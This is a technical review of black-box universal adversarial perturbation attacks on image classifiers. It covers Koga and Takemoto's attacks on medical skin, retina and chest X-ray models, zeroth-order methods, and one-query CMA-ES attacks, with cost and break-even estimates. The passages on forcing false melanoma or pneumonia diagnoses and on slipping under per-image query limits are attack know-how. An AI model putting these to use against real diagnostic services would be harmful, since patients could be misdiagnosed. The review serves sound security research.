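Koga and Takemoto attacked Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks trained first on ImageNet and then on medical images. They used some of the test images for the search, since a black-box attacker wouldn't normally have the training data, and measured the results on the rest.

| Task | Classes | Images in the search | Held-out images | Budget (share of average image norm) |
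|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 7 | 1,000 | 2,015 | 4% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 800 | 2,560 | 8% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 200 | 340 | 4% |

The next table gives the fooling rates on held-out images, in per cent, with the rate for random noise of the same size in brackets.

| Task and norm | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, L2 | 78.8 (13.6) | 71.9 (11.1) | 76.6 (5.3) |
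| Skin, L-infinity | 65.6 (10.2) | 33.9 (8.6) | 38.9 (3.6) |
| Retina, L2 | 31.7 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 40.9 (0.7) |
| Retina, L-infinity | 44.9 (3.3) | 69.3 (4.3) | 75.1 (2.0) |
| Chest, L2 | 41.8 (2.1) | 51.5 (5.9) | 50.0 (1.8) |
| Chest, L-infinity | 44.1 (2.6) | 50.9 (6.2) | 50.0 (2.4) |

All 18 perturbations beat random noise, most by a wide margin. But if a universal perturbation has to change most labels, only eight qualify, some only narrowly, and two more change exactly 50%. The chest X-ray figures understate the damage, since making the model label every X-ray "pneumonia" gives a fooling rate of only about 50%. The skin result for Inception-v3 hardly depended on the random seed, since Koga and Takemoto got similar rates when they repeated the L2 attack with different seeds.

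L2 perturbations worked better on skin photographs, and L-infinity perturbations worked better on retinal scans. A likely reason is that retinal scans are mostly dark. A dark image with a few bright pixels has a small L2 norm but a large L-infinity norm, so 8% of its L2 norm is a much tighter limit than 8% of its L-infinity norm. For example, if a tenth of the pixels have a value of 200 and the rest are zero, the L-infinity limit allows a perturbation with about three times the L2 norm that the L2 limit allows.

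### Aiming at one diagnosis

For each task, Koga and Takemoto targeted the most serious diagnosis with one perturbation and a harmless diagnosis with another. They used L2 budgets for the skin and chest images and L-infinity budgets for the retinal scans. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that the model put in the target class, with the figure for random noise in brackets.

| Target class | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
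|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60.9 (10.4) | 81.2 (10.6) | 79.0 (7.7) |
| Abnormal blood vessels under the retina | 92.2 (25.2) | 93.5 (24.8) | 97.9 (24.6) |
| Pneumonia | 91.8 (45.9) | 97.6 (42.4) | 97.1 (48.5) |
| Naevus (ordinary mole) | 63.8 (64.8) | 76.0 (66.6) | 80.0 (72.4) |
| Normal retina | 27.3 (27.2) | 28.6 (28.3) | 25.1 (26.5) |
| Normal chest | 67.1 (54.4) | 53.8 (57.6) | 97.4 (51.5) |

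All nine attempts to make the models report the serious diagnosis succeeded. Of the nine attempts to make them report the harmless one, only the attack on VGG-16 with chest X-rays clearly succeeded. Three others gained between 7 and 13 points over noise, and five gained nothing. With noise, VGG-16 already classified 72.4% of images as naevus. The perturbation raised this to 80.0%, moving only about a quarter of the remaining images.

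Koga and Takemoto suggest that unbalanced classes may be part of the cause. Most skin images are naevi, so their scores for "naevus" are already high and few changes can raise the total. This can't explain the result for the retinal scans, which they divided equally among four classes. Suitable perturbations existed for those scans, since white-box perturbations aimed at the same class had high success rates, but the search didn't find them. One possible reason is that plain scores change very little near zero. If the model gives nearly all diseased scans a "normal" score close to 0, even a helpful change hardly raises the total.

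The targeted results also show that an untargeted search can miss better perturbations. On Inception-v3, the untargeted attack fooled the model on 44.9% of retinal scans. The perturbation aimed at the abnormal blood vessels class put 92.2% of scans in that class, compared with about 25% without an attack, so it must have changed the model's label for at least 67% of scans. Both attacks had the same budget and the same access to the model. The untargeted attack moved many of the scans into one of two disease classes. Aiming at one class may have helped because the scores from all the images then guided the search in the same direction.

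### More images, and the gap to white-box attacks

Koga and Takemoto repeated the untargeted L2 attack on skin photographs with 100, 500 and 1,000 images. With 100, the fooling rate on held-out images was above 50% for Inception-v3 and VGG-16 but only about 30% for ResNet-50. With 500, it was above 60% for all three. The perturbations always worked better on the images used in the search than on held-out ones, but the gap shrank as the set grew. Perturbations from a small set therefore depended partly on the particular images in it.

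Koga and Takemoto compared their results with the white-box results in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). On skin photographs with Inception-v3 and an L2 budget, the white-box perturbation fooled the model on about 90% of images and the score-based one on about 80%. Across the tasks, untargeted success rates were 70% to 90% for white-box attacks and 40% to 80% for score-based attacks, excluding the score-based failures that performed about the same as random noise. Targeted white-box attacks had success rates above 90%.

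This gap reflects more than access to gradients, because the white-box attacks also used seven to ten times as many images, for example 7,000 skin photographs instead of 1,000. The score-based attack was still improving as its image set grew, so a larger set might have narrowed the gap, though it would have required more queries.

On the chest X-rays, white-box perturbations reached a fooling rate of about 80%, while the score-based ones stayed near 50%. To reach 80%, one perturbation has to make the network classify many normal images as pneumonia and many pneumonia images as normal. A fixed perturbation can't do this to a linear classifier, so the white-box attack must have exploited the curvature of the network's decision boundary, which the score-based search failed to do.

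### The bill in queries

Each trial perturbation takes one query per image, and each iteration takes one or two trials. For the skin photographs, the total is therefore

$$1{,}000\times5{,}000\times(1\text{ to }2)=5\text{ to }10\text{ million queries}$$

plus 1,000 queries for the clean images. The retinal search takes 4 to 8 million and the chest search 1 to 2 million. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth late in a search, when most trials fail and the attacker has to test both signs.

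The skin attack would cost $12,000 to $24,000 at the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for Clarifai, and it would take about 6 to 12 days at ten queries a second. These figures exclude the grid search Koga and Takemoto used to choose the step size and the range of frequencies. They ran the attack with different combinations of settings and kept the best. Even a grid of nine full runs would take 45 to 90 million queries.

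Koga and Takemoto give the upper limit on queries as the number of iterations times the number of images, which is 5 million here. This counts only one trial per iteration, but their algorithm allows two, so the real limit is 10 million.

### How many images must the attacker fool to break even?

Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries matters little for a universal perturbation, because the attacker can reuse it on any number of images. They add that attacking the same 1,000 images one at a time with SimBA has the same upper limit on queries. On this view, the universal attack needs fewer queries per image than separate attacks once the attacker uses the perturbation on further images.

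But attacks on single images rarely reach their upper limit, because they stop once the label changes. The universal search stops early only if it fools the model on every image in the set, which is unlikely when the final fooling rate is below 80%. A fairer comparison uses the average number of queries for a successful single-image attack, $\bar q$. If the universal search takes $Q$ queries and has a fooling rate of $r$, it breaks even after

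$$N=\frac{Q}{r\,\bar q}$$

images. The fooling rate belongs in the formula because the attacker gets only $rN$ successes from adding the perturbation to $N$ images. The next table uses a fooling rate of 75%, which is about the average for the L2 attacks on skin photographs.

| Alternative attack on single images | Mean queries per success | Break-even at 5 million queries | Break-even at 10 million queries |
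|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, if it always ran for 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 1,300 images | 2,700 images |
| SimBA with cosine patterns, as measured on ResNet-50 | 1,283 | 5,200 images | 10,400 images |
| Square Attack, as measured on Inception-v3 | about 200 | 33,000 images | 67,000 images |
| An attack that needs only dozens of queries | 50 | 133,000 images | 267,000 images |

These figures are rough because the measured averages come from ImageNet classifiers and different query budgets, and no one has run the attacks side by side on the medical models. The ImageNet average for SimBA also includes the few images on which it failed. By these estimates, if there are more than several thousand images to attack, the universal search takes fewer total queries than running SimBA on each image. Compared with the best recent attacks, it takes fewer only after tens or hundreds of thousands of images.

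Searching over fewer images can lower the number of images an attacker must target before a universal perturbation takes fewer total queries than attacking each image separately. With 100 images, the search takes 0.5 to 1 million queries, a tenth as many as with the larger set, and that threshold is about 800 to 1,600 images when compared with SimBA. The perturbation succeeds less often than one from the larger set, fooling Inception-v3 and VGG-16 on a little over half of the held-out photographs.

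So Koga and Takemoto are right that each further image requires no more queries, but wrong about what the attack requires overall. The attacker must complete the entire search before gaining anything, the service must accept millions of closely related queries from one customer, and the model must stay the same long enough. A clinic that classifies 100 skin photographs a day would need 52 to 104 days to reach the SimBA break-even point. If its supplier replaces the model before then, the attacker may have to start again.

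Query counts don't capture the value of reuse, though. An attacker can add a finished perturbation to a new image immediately, without querying the target, which matters if the image goes straight from a camera to the classifier. But an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified has little use for a perturbation that fails on a quarter of images, since a single-image attack takes fewer queries and is more likely to work.

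### Earlier universal attacks with estimated gradients

Koga and Takemoto describe ZOO, SimBA and similar score-based methods as limited to input-dependent attacks. They mention two other black-box routes to universal perturbations, one that trains a generator network and one that uses fixed wave patterns. They also considered using estimated gradients in a white-box universal algorithm, but thought this might take unrealistically long to compute.

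Two papers that they don't cite had already built perturbations for several images from estimated gradients. Any claim to the first score-based universal attack must be weighed against both. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues presented ZO-SVRG in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) and used it to search for one perturbation that would fool a network on ten images.

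An attacker who estimates gradients over a set of images has two sources of noise. One is the random choice of directions, as in any NES-style attack. The other arises because the attacker saves queries by using only a few images in each step, and those images may not be typical of the set. ZO-SVRG reduces the noise from the images. The attacker first estimates the gradient over the whole set at a reference perturbation $\delta_0$. At each later perturbation $\delta$, the attacker picks a small batch $I$ and combines three estimates:

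$$\hat v=\hat g_I(\delta)-\hat g_I(\delta_0)+\hat g(\delta_0)$$

The first two terms use the same batch, so anything unusual about those images largely cancels while $\delta$ is close to $\delta_0$. This leaves the change in the gradient since the reference point, which the attacker adds to the estimate for the full set. After ten steps, the attacker chooses a new reference point.

Liu and colleagues tested ZO-SVRG on ten MNIST images of the digit 1, using a network with 99.4% accuracy. With 30 random directions per estimate, the successful images had an average L2 distortion of 3.67, compared with 5.22 for ordinary zeroth-order gradient descent, but ZO-SVRG needed about 380 times as many function evaluations to reach the same attack loss.

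The result is also not quite a universal perturbation in the usual sense. To keep pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, Liu and colleagues added the shared vector $w$ inside a hyperbolic tangent:

$$x_i'=\tfrac12\tanh\big(\tanh^{-1}(2x_i)+w\big)$$

The vector $w$ is the same for every image, but the resulting change in a pixel depends on its original value. If $w$ is 0.5 at some position, a pixel value of 0 rises by 0.23, while a value of 0.4 rises by only 0.06.

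ZO-AdaMM came a year later, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*. The method is an Adam-style attack that later work on single images used as a baseline. In its universal version, the attacker adds the same $\delta$ directly to the pixels of $M$ images and minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(x_i+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $f$ is a margin loss that stops at zero, so the search can concentrate on images that still have their original label.

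The attack used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and Inception-v3. After 40,000 iterations, ZO-AdaMM's perturbation fooled the model on 84% of the photographs, with a squared L2 norm of 38.4. A version of the NES attack reached 74% with a squared norm of 67.7. ZO-AdaMM's perturbation has an L2 norm of 6.2 when pixel values span a range of 1. This is somewhat less than the white-box limit of 2,000 used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which is 7.8 on the same scale.

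The stated settings use one image and ten random directions per iteration. At 11 queries per iteration, the search would take about 440,000 queries, far fewer than Koga and Takemoto's 5 to 10 million. A gradient method can work with one image at a time because the errors from different images average out over many small steps. This is harder in a hill-climbing search such as SimBA, because an attacker who tested each change on only one image would keep changes that help on that image and harm the rest.

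### Fitting a batch is easier than generalising

Neither paper reports a test on held-out images. Liu and colleagues measured success on the same ten digits they used in the search, and Chen and colleagues on the same 100 photographs. This matters because a perturbation can fool a model on every image in a batch without using anything the images have in common.

Suppose each of $m$ images needs its loss to rise by $c$, and their gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$ all have length $G$ and are at right angles to one another. The shortest perturbation that works on image $i$ alone is $\frac{c}{G^2}g_i$, with length $c/G$. Adding up these perturbations gives

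$$\delta=\frac{c}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_i\qquad\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt m\,\frac{c}{G}$$

Each image's loss rises by exactly $c$, because the other images' terms are at right angles to its gradient. The combined perturbation therefore fools the model on all $m$ images and is only $\sqrt m$ times as long as a perturbation for one image. That is 3.2 times as long for ten images and 10 times as long for 100. If a new image's gradient is at right angles to all the others, the perturbation has no effect on that image.

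ZO-AdaMM's 84% doesn't by itself show whether its perturbation would work on other photographs. Real gradients share directions, so it may well do so, but it was also long enough to succeed without any shared direction. In the ZOO experiments, a white-box attack on single images fooled Inception-v3 with a perturbation whose L2 length averaged 0.37. On the linear model above, fooling the network on 84 unrelated images would take a length of about 0.37 times $\sqrt{84}$, or 3.4. ZO-AdaMM's perturbation had a length of 6.2.

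The ten digits are even weaker evidence, because they all belong to one class. The same is true of a smaller ZO-AdaMM experiment on ten photographs of bramblings, a kind of finch. Chen and colleagues observed that the perturbations picked out the regions most useful for recognising that bird. Such a pattern could work on other images of bramblings but have little effect on an image of a lorry.

ZO-AdaMM's constraints also depend on the batch, because every perturbed image must stay within the allowed pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5. If the values at one position run from −0.4 to 0.3 across the batch, the shared change there must lie between −0.1 and 0.2. If one image is black there and another is white, the change must be zero. A new image may have a value outside the batch's range. The attacker may then have to clip the perturbed pixel, so that image doesn't get exactly the same perturbation.

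The ZO-SVRG and ZO-AdaMM papers used scores to search for one perturbation for several images before Koga and Takemoto did. Koga and Takemoto were the first of the three to test their perturbations on hundreds or thousands of images not used in the search, and to compare them with random noise.

### Newer searches

Recent work on zeroth-order optimisation often uses universal perturbations as a test problem. *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (Ye, Hang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the noise from both the random directions and the choice of images. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it only along the directions just measured. At each step, the attacker finds the point on the edge of the budget that looks best according to this estimate and moves the perturbation part of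 the way towards it, so the perturbation never leaves the budget.

Ye and colleagues attacked an MNIST network using 1,131 images of the digit 1, and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 using 45,628 photographs from all ten classes. For a given number of queries, their method had the highest success rate of the methods they compared. They measured success on the same images they attacked. Like Liu and colleagues, they added the shared vector inside a hyperbolic tangent.

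The CIFAR-10 test is still better evidence of universality than the tests on ten digits or 100 photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 gradients can be at right angles to one another. A perturbation that fools the model on a large share of 45,628 photographs therefore can't contain an independent change for each one, and would probably work on new photographs too. The MNIST set also has more images than each image has pixels (784), but it doesn't test digits other than 1.

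Scaling these methods up to ordinary photographs is difficult. Under Ye and colleagues' assumptions, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ for $d$ pixel values and $n$ images. Using a hundred times as many images raises this limit only tenfold, but going from CIFAR-10 images to the larger inputs of Inception-v3 raises it about 800-fold.

*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (Rando, Traoré and colleagues, 2025) uses random directions at right angles to one another, so that no two queries measure the same thing. Like ZO-SVRG, the method must estimate the gradient for the full set of images at regular intervals. It does this one pixel value at a time, which takes $n(d+1)$ queries for $n$ images of $d$ pixel values each. Ten MNIST images would need 7,850 queries and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images about 3.1 million.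 For 1,000 Inception-v3 inputs, a single estimate would take 268 million queries, at least 27 times as many as Koga and Takemoto's entire search.

Evolutionary attacks, such as genetic algorithms, can also search for universal perturbations. Each generation needs one query per image for every new candidate, so testing 50 candidates on 1,000 images takes 50,000 queries. One such attack, published in January 2026, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and ViT-B/16's from 81.1% to 58.2%. The perturbation therefore changed the label of at least 59% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and at least 28% of those that ViT-B/16 had. The attack used a different size limit from Koga and Takemoto's, so these figures can't show which search is better. The smaller drop for ViT-B/16 fits the earlier evidence that universal perturbations are less effective against vision transformers.

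## Can it be done with only one or two queries per image?

In Koga and Takemoto's search, the attacker queries each image at least 5,000 times, with a slightly different perturbation each time. A service that compares incoming images could notice so many near-copies. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott and colleagues (2021) looked for universal perturbations while letting the attacker query each image only once or twice before moving on to a new one.

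The rule limits the number of queries near any image to $q$:

$$\#\{\text{queries } z:\ \lVert z-x\rVert\le r\}\;\le\; q\qquad\text{for every image } x$$

Here $r$ is the distance within which two inputs count as versions of the same picture. Under this rule, an attacker working on a single image can barely search, because $q=1$ allows only one guess. A universal search can do better, because the scores from one image help the attacker choose a perturbation for the next.

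The rule also makes it harder to find out an image's class, which the attacker must know to lower that class's score in an untargeted attack. With $q=1$, querying the clean image would use up the only query, so the attacker needs images whose classes are already known. A targeted attack can use any photographs, since the attacker only has to raise the target class's score.

### A small patch repeated across the image

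Willmott and colleagues shrink the search by looking for a small square patch and tiling it across the whole image. For example, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and 49 copies of it cover a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 values. Changing one value in the patch changes 49 values in the image at once, so their effects add up.

Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so a pattern that disturbs a filter in one place should also disturb it in others. The repeated patch also looks the same after a shift of one patch width, so it can't depend on where the object is in any photograph. But the best universal perturbation for a network may not be a repeated pattern.

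"Tiling" means something else in the Bandits attack, where the tiles don't repeat and each has its own constant change. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses the same kind of tile.

### CMA-ES: learning where to search

For the one-query attack, Willmott and colleagues use CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains, the method keeps a Gaussian distribution over possible solutions. In each generation it draws $\lambda$ candidates from that distribution, ranks them and moves the distribution towards the best:

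$$x_k = m+\sigma\, z_k,\quad z_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C)\qquad\qquad m\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,x_{i:\lambda}$$

The vector $m$ is the centre of the distribution, $\sigma$ sets the overall step size and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the distribution's shape. The $i$-th best candidate is $x_{i:\lambda}$. The $\mu$ best candidates get positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the best candidate gets the largest weight.

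Suppose a patch has two values, and the search starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 1 and a variance of 1 for each value. The attacker wants to raise the loss and tests four candidates.

| Candidate | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 2.4 | 2/3 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2.1 | 1/3 |
| (−0.4, 0.9) | 1.7 | 0 |
| (−1.1, −0.3) | 1.5 | 0 |

The new centre is (0.93, 0.13). The weighted average of the squared successful steps is 0.88 for the first value and 0.29 for the second. CMA-ES mixes a small share of these numbers into $C$, so the next candidates will vary more in the first value than in the second. A separate rule increases $\sigma$ when successive moves of the centre point the same way and decreases it when they cancel out.

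The update depends only on the order of the losses. If the best candidate's loss were 24 instead of 2.4, the new centre would be the same. This protects the search from images with huge cross-entropy losses, which can dominate an average.

CMA-ES needs a small search space because the matrix $C$ has an entry for every pair of values. A patch of 3,072 values needs a matrix of about 9.4 million entries, but a full Inception-v3 input would need one of about 72 billion. Meunier and colleagues call the method "catastrophically slow in high dimension". With their own tiles, however, it attacked single images efficiently. On Inception-v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, it succeeded 99.2% of the time and used an average of 630 queries.

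### The one-query attack

The attacker has a large supply of images and uses each one once:

1. Choose the size of the patch and a starting distribution for CMA-ES.
2. Draw $\lambda$ patches from the distribution. Repeat each patch across a full image and keep the result within the perturbation budget.
3. Give each candidate its own batch of unused images. Add the candidate to those images, query each image once and average the losses.
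4. Rank the candidates by their average losses.
5. Update the centre, shape and step size of the distribution.
6. Discard the images and return to step 2, until the images run out or the perturbation is good enough.

In their untargeted tests, Willmott and colleagues used 150 candidates per generation and one image per candidate. At that rate, 40,000 images are enough for 266 generations and 500 images for only three.

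If the attacker uses each image only once, every new image tests a perturbation chosen before the attacker saw that image. The results during the search therefore already indicate how well the perturbation works on unfamiliar images.

### Differences between images drown the signal

The difficulty is in step 4. Each candidate gets different images, so a candidate may rank highly only because its images were easy to fool.

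Suppose losses vary between images with a standard deviation of 2, and one candidate raises the average loss by 0.05 more than another. With one image each, the better candidate ranks first only about 50.7% of the time. If the attacker instead tests each candidate on its own batch of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{n}+\frac{2^2}{n}}=\frac{2.83}{\sqrt n}$$

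Bringing this down to 0.05 takes 3,200 images per candidate, or 6,400 queries in all.

Now suppose the attacker queries the same images with both candidates and subtracts the two losses for each image. An image that is hard to fool lowers both losses by about the same amount, so its effect mostly cancels. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is $0.1/\sqrt n$. Four images are then enough for a standard error of 0.05, which takes eight queries instead of 6,400.

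An estimate whose standard error is as large as the effect is still weak evidence, because its sign would be wrong about one time in six. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images in either case, which means 12,800 per candidate or 16 in total.

### Why one query can still work

The one-query attack works despite these poor rankings because the attacker doesn't need to rank any two candidates correctly. The new centre is an average over many candidates, each tested on a different image, so much of the error from the random choice of images cancels within a generation, and more of it cancels over hundreds of generations.

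Larger trial steps also help. Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation, the candidates' true average losses have a standard deviation of $s$, and the attacker averages the better half of the candidates with equal weights. The expected gain per generation is then about

$$\frac{0.8\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+2^2}}$$

With $s=0.05$ the gain is 0.001, compared with 0.04 if all images had the same loss. If the attacker makes the trial steps ten times as large, so that $s=0.5$, the gain is 0.097, almost a hundred times as much. The perturbation budget and the curvature of the loss limit how far the attacker can increase the step size.

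Hansen's related advice for noisy problems is to move the centre by only part of the calculated distance. Increasing the step size to compensate makes the trial steps larger while keeping the actual moves the same.

A larger population is another remedy. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2024) finds that, for an idealised test function, the ratio of signal to noise in the updates is roughly proportional to $\lambda/d$, where $\lambda$ is the number of candidates and $d$ is the number of values being optimised. The usual default is $4+\lfloor 3\ln d\rfloor$ candidates, which gives 28 for a patch of 3,072 values. Using 150 candidates, as Willmott and colleagues did, would raise the ratio about fivefold.

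Newer versions of CMA-ES adjust to noise automatically. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) describes variants that measure the uncertainty, enlarge the population or shorten the updates. An attacker can test a candidate several times and average the results without breaking the one-query rule, as long as each test uses a new image.

### The two-query attack

With two queries per image, the attacker can use paired differences:

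1. Start with a patch and draw a small random step. Form two versions of the patch that differ by this step.
2. Take a batch of unused images and query each image twice, once with each version.
3. Subtract the two losses for each image and average the differences over the batch.
4. Divide the average by the length of the step. This estimates the slope of the average loss along the step, as finite differences do for a single image.
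5. Use the slopes along one or more random steps to move the patch in the direction that raises the loss, and keep it within the budget.
6. Discard the images and start again with new ones.

Suppose the three images in a batch have losses of 0.40, 3.10 and 6.20 with one version of the patch and 0.47, 3.13 and 6.25 with the other. The losses vary widely between images, but the second version raises them by only 0.07, 0.03 and 0.05. It does better on all three images, with an average gain of 0.05.

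### One-point and two-point feedback

Researchers in optimisation theory have studied the same choice in general form. In one-point feedback, the searcher sees one value of the loss for each random sample (here, an image), while in two-point feedback it sees two values for the same sample.

A gradient estimate from one point multiplies a random direction by the loss divided by the step length $h$:

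$$\hat g_{\text{one}}=\frac{L(x+hu)}{h}\,u\qquad\qquad \hat g_{\text{two}}=\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x)}{h}\,u$$

Suppose the loss is 2, its slope along $u$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.01. The two-point estimate is $0.5u$. The one-point estimate is $200.5u$ if the searcher draws $u$ and $-199.5u$ if the searcher draws $-u$. These two average to the correct $0.5u$, but each is about 400 times too large in magnitude, and a smaller $h$ makes the error larger.

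*A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reduces this error by subtracting the previous step's loss, which requires no extra query. *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (Ye and Chang, 2025) proves that this method can match the best two-point rate if the loss is convex, doesn't change too steeply and contains no randomness.

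But the one-query attacker measures the previous loss on a different image. Suppose losses average 3 and have a standard deviation of 2 across images. The attacker multiplies the random direction by a number, then divides by the step length. For a small step, the typical size of that number depends on what the attacker subtracts from the loss.

| Subtracted from the loss | Typical size of the remainder | Queries per image |
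|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 1 |
| The previous image's loss | 2.8 | 1 |
| The average of many recent losses | 2.0 | 1 |
| The same image's loss without the step | 0.1 | 2 |

Subtracting losses from earlier queries removes the level they share, but not the differences between images. Ye and Chang call such corrections "largely ineffective" when each value includes fresh randomness. Making two queries doesn't solve the problem either if they use different images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that the estimates are then somewhat less noisy, but the convergence rate is the same as for the one-point method.

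Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how much the second value can save. Let $a$ be the allowed gap between the average loss reached and the best possible average loss. Leaving out constants, the number of samples needed in the worst case is

$$\text{one value per sample:}\ \ \frac{d^2}{a^2}\qquad\qquad\text{two values per sample:}\ \ \frac{d}{a^2}$$

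No method can beat the first figure on every problem of this kind, while known methods achieve the second. For a patch of 3,072 values and a gap of 0.1, the formulas give about 940 million samples with one query each, or 307,000 with two.

Further queries per image help much less than the second, which removes the variation between images. With $m$ paired differences for each image, all sharing one baseline query, the number of images needed is roughly proportional to $1/m$ as long as $m$ is much smaller than $d$. Going from two queries per image to ten therefore cuts the number of images to about a ninth, but reduces the total number of queries by only about 44%.

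### What the theory leaves out

Duchi and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, which means its graph has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. They also assume that the loss can't change too steeply and that the search stays in a bounded region. The perturbation budget bounds the search, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in the perturbation. For non-convex losses, the usual guarantee is only that the search reaches a nearly flat point, which may still be a poor perturbation.

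The lower limit also describes the worst problem in a large class, which may be far harder than fooling an image classifier. Duchi and colleagues point out that the gap between one value per sample and two generally disappears for linear losses. In the ordinary Euclidean setting, for example, the two rates are the same apart from logarithmic factors. With a linear loss, the searcher can take large trial steps without any error from curvature, which makes the differences between images less important. A classifier whose loss is close to linear over the whole perturbation budget could therefore be much easier to attack with one query per image than the general formula suggests.

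Finally, the theory measures the average loss, while the attacker wants to change labels. A search can come close to the best average loss without having the best fooling rate.

### Untargeted results

Willmott and colleagues compared the two attacks with the same number of images, so the two-query attack made twice as many queries.

| Classifier | Images | Success with one query per image | Success with two queries per image |
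|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 40,000 | 67.45% | 71.45% |
| Inception-v3 | 40,000 | 21.95% | 45.77% |

On DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, the order was reversed and the one-query attack did better.

The MNIST result shows how much the second query can save when images are scarce. With 150 candidates per generation, 500 images at one query each allow CMA-ES only three generations. Even 1,000 single queries, the number the two-query attack used, would allow only six. One query per image may still work on digits, since Willmott and colleagues report fooling most MNIST and CIFAR-10 images under the same rule.

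On ResNet-50, the second query added only four percentage points, possibly because 40,000 images were enough for both searches to get close to the best that a repeated patch can do. The two attacks also search differently, since CMA-ES ranks widely spread candidates while paired differences measure local slopes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second query. The DenseNet-161 result is further evidence that the worst-case theory doesn't describe these networks well.

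The abstract says the untargeted attacks fool ImageNet classifiers on more than 60% to 70% of inputs. This matches the results on ResNet-50, but on Inception-v3 even the two-query attack failed on more than half of the images. The abstract also says the perturbation works on "any input", but none of these success rates supports that.

With random noise, Meunier and colleagues found a similar difference between networks. They shifted each square tile of an image by a random constant at the limit of an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and tried one such pattern per image, with no search. The patterns fooled all three networks surprisingly often, but Inception-v3 less often than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, and they suggest that some sizes may be less sensitive to the pattern.

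Part of the one-query attack's success may come from structure alone, because a repeated patch is a strongly structured pattern. The best control would be a random patch of the same size and strength, repeated in the same way, since ordinary pixel noise is usually a much weaker attack than structured noise.

### Targeted results

Getting a classifier to assign images to one chosen class is much harder. On ImageNet classifiers, the targeted attacks took 4 million to 40 million queries and put 21% to 52% of images in the target class. Without an attack, about 0.1% of a balanced set of images would be in that class, since there are 1,000 classes.

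The abstract reports higher targeted success rates on ImageNet, above 20% with one query per image and 66% with two. But the highest ImageNet result in the paper's table of targeted attacks is 51.92%. The paper gives a figure of 66.8% for MNIST, which the abstract may have misreported as an ImageNet result. The table is the better source for the ImageNet results.

The supply of images is also a problem. At one query per image, an attack that makes 40 million queries needs 40 million different images, nearly three times the 14 million extra images that Willmott and colleagues name as a source. An attacker with only those 14 million would have to query each about three times or find more images elsewhere.

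### Few queries per image or few queries in total

"You only query once" means one query per image. The total number of queries can still be very large, as a comparison with the earlier attacks shows.

| Attack | Queries near each image | Different images | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, one Inception-v3 image | about 200 | 1 | about 200 |
| SimBA with cosine patterns, one ResNet-50 image | about 1,300 | 1 | about 1,300 |
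| ZO-AdaMM, universal | about 4,400 | 100 | about 440,000 |
| Koga and Takemoto, skin photographs | 5,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 to 10 million |
| One-query attack, untargeted | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Two-query attack, untargeted | 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| One-query attack, targeted | 1 | 40 million | 40 million |

The untargeted attacks are cheap and fast. At Clarifai's old price, 40,000 queries would cost $96, and at ten queries a second they would take a little over an hour. Koga and Takemoto's search takes at least 125 times as many queries. The classifiers and images differ, so the ratio isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but the lower figure shows that a universal search from scores need not take millions of queries.

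This lowers the number of images a universal attack needs to break even. Once an attacker has about 46 images to fool, the one-query attack on ResNet-50, with its 67.45% success rate, takes fewer total queries than running SimBA on each image. Compared with Square Attack, which averaged 73 queries per image on ResNet-50, the break-even point is about 800 images. These estimates are rough because the attacks may differ in the size of their perturbations, but they are far below the thousands or tens of thousands of images that Koga and Takemoto's search needs to break even.

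The targeted attack, by contrast, would need forty million queries, which would cost $96,000 and take about 46 days at ten queries a second. At a success rate of about 20%, the attacker would need roughly 25,000 images to break even with the pixel version of SimBA.

An attacker limited to one or two queries per image also needs many images of the right kind. ImageNet has more than enough for the untargeted attack, but the skin photographs Koga and Takemoto used for their search and tests, plus those used in the white-box comparison, total only about 10,000. At one query per image, an attacker with all of them could make about 10,000 queries, a quarter of the number in the ImageNet tests, and would have no images left for checking the result.

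### Later work still reuses the same images

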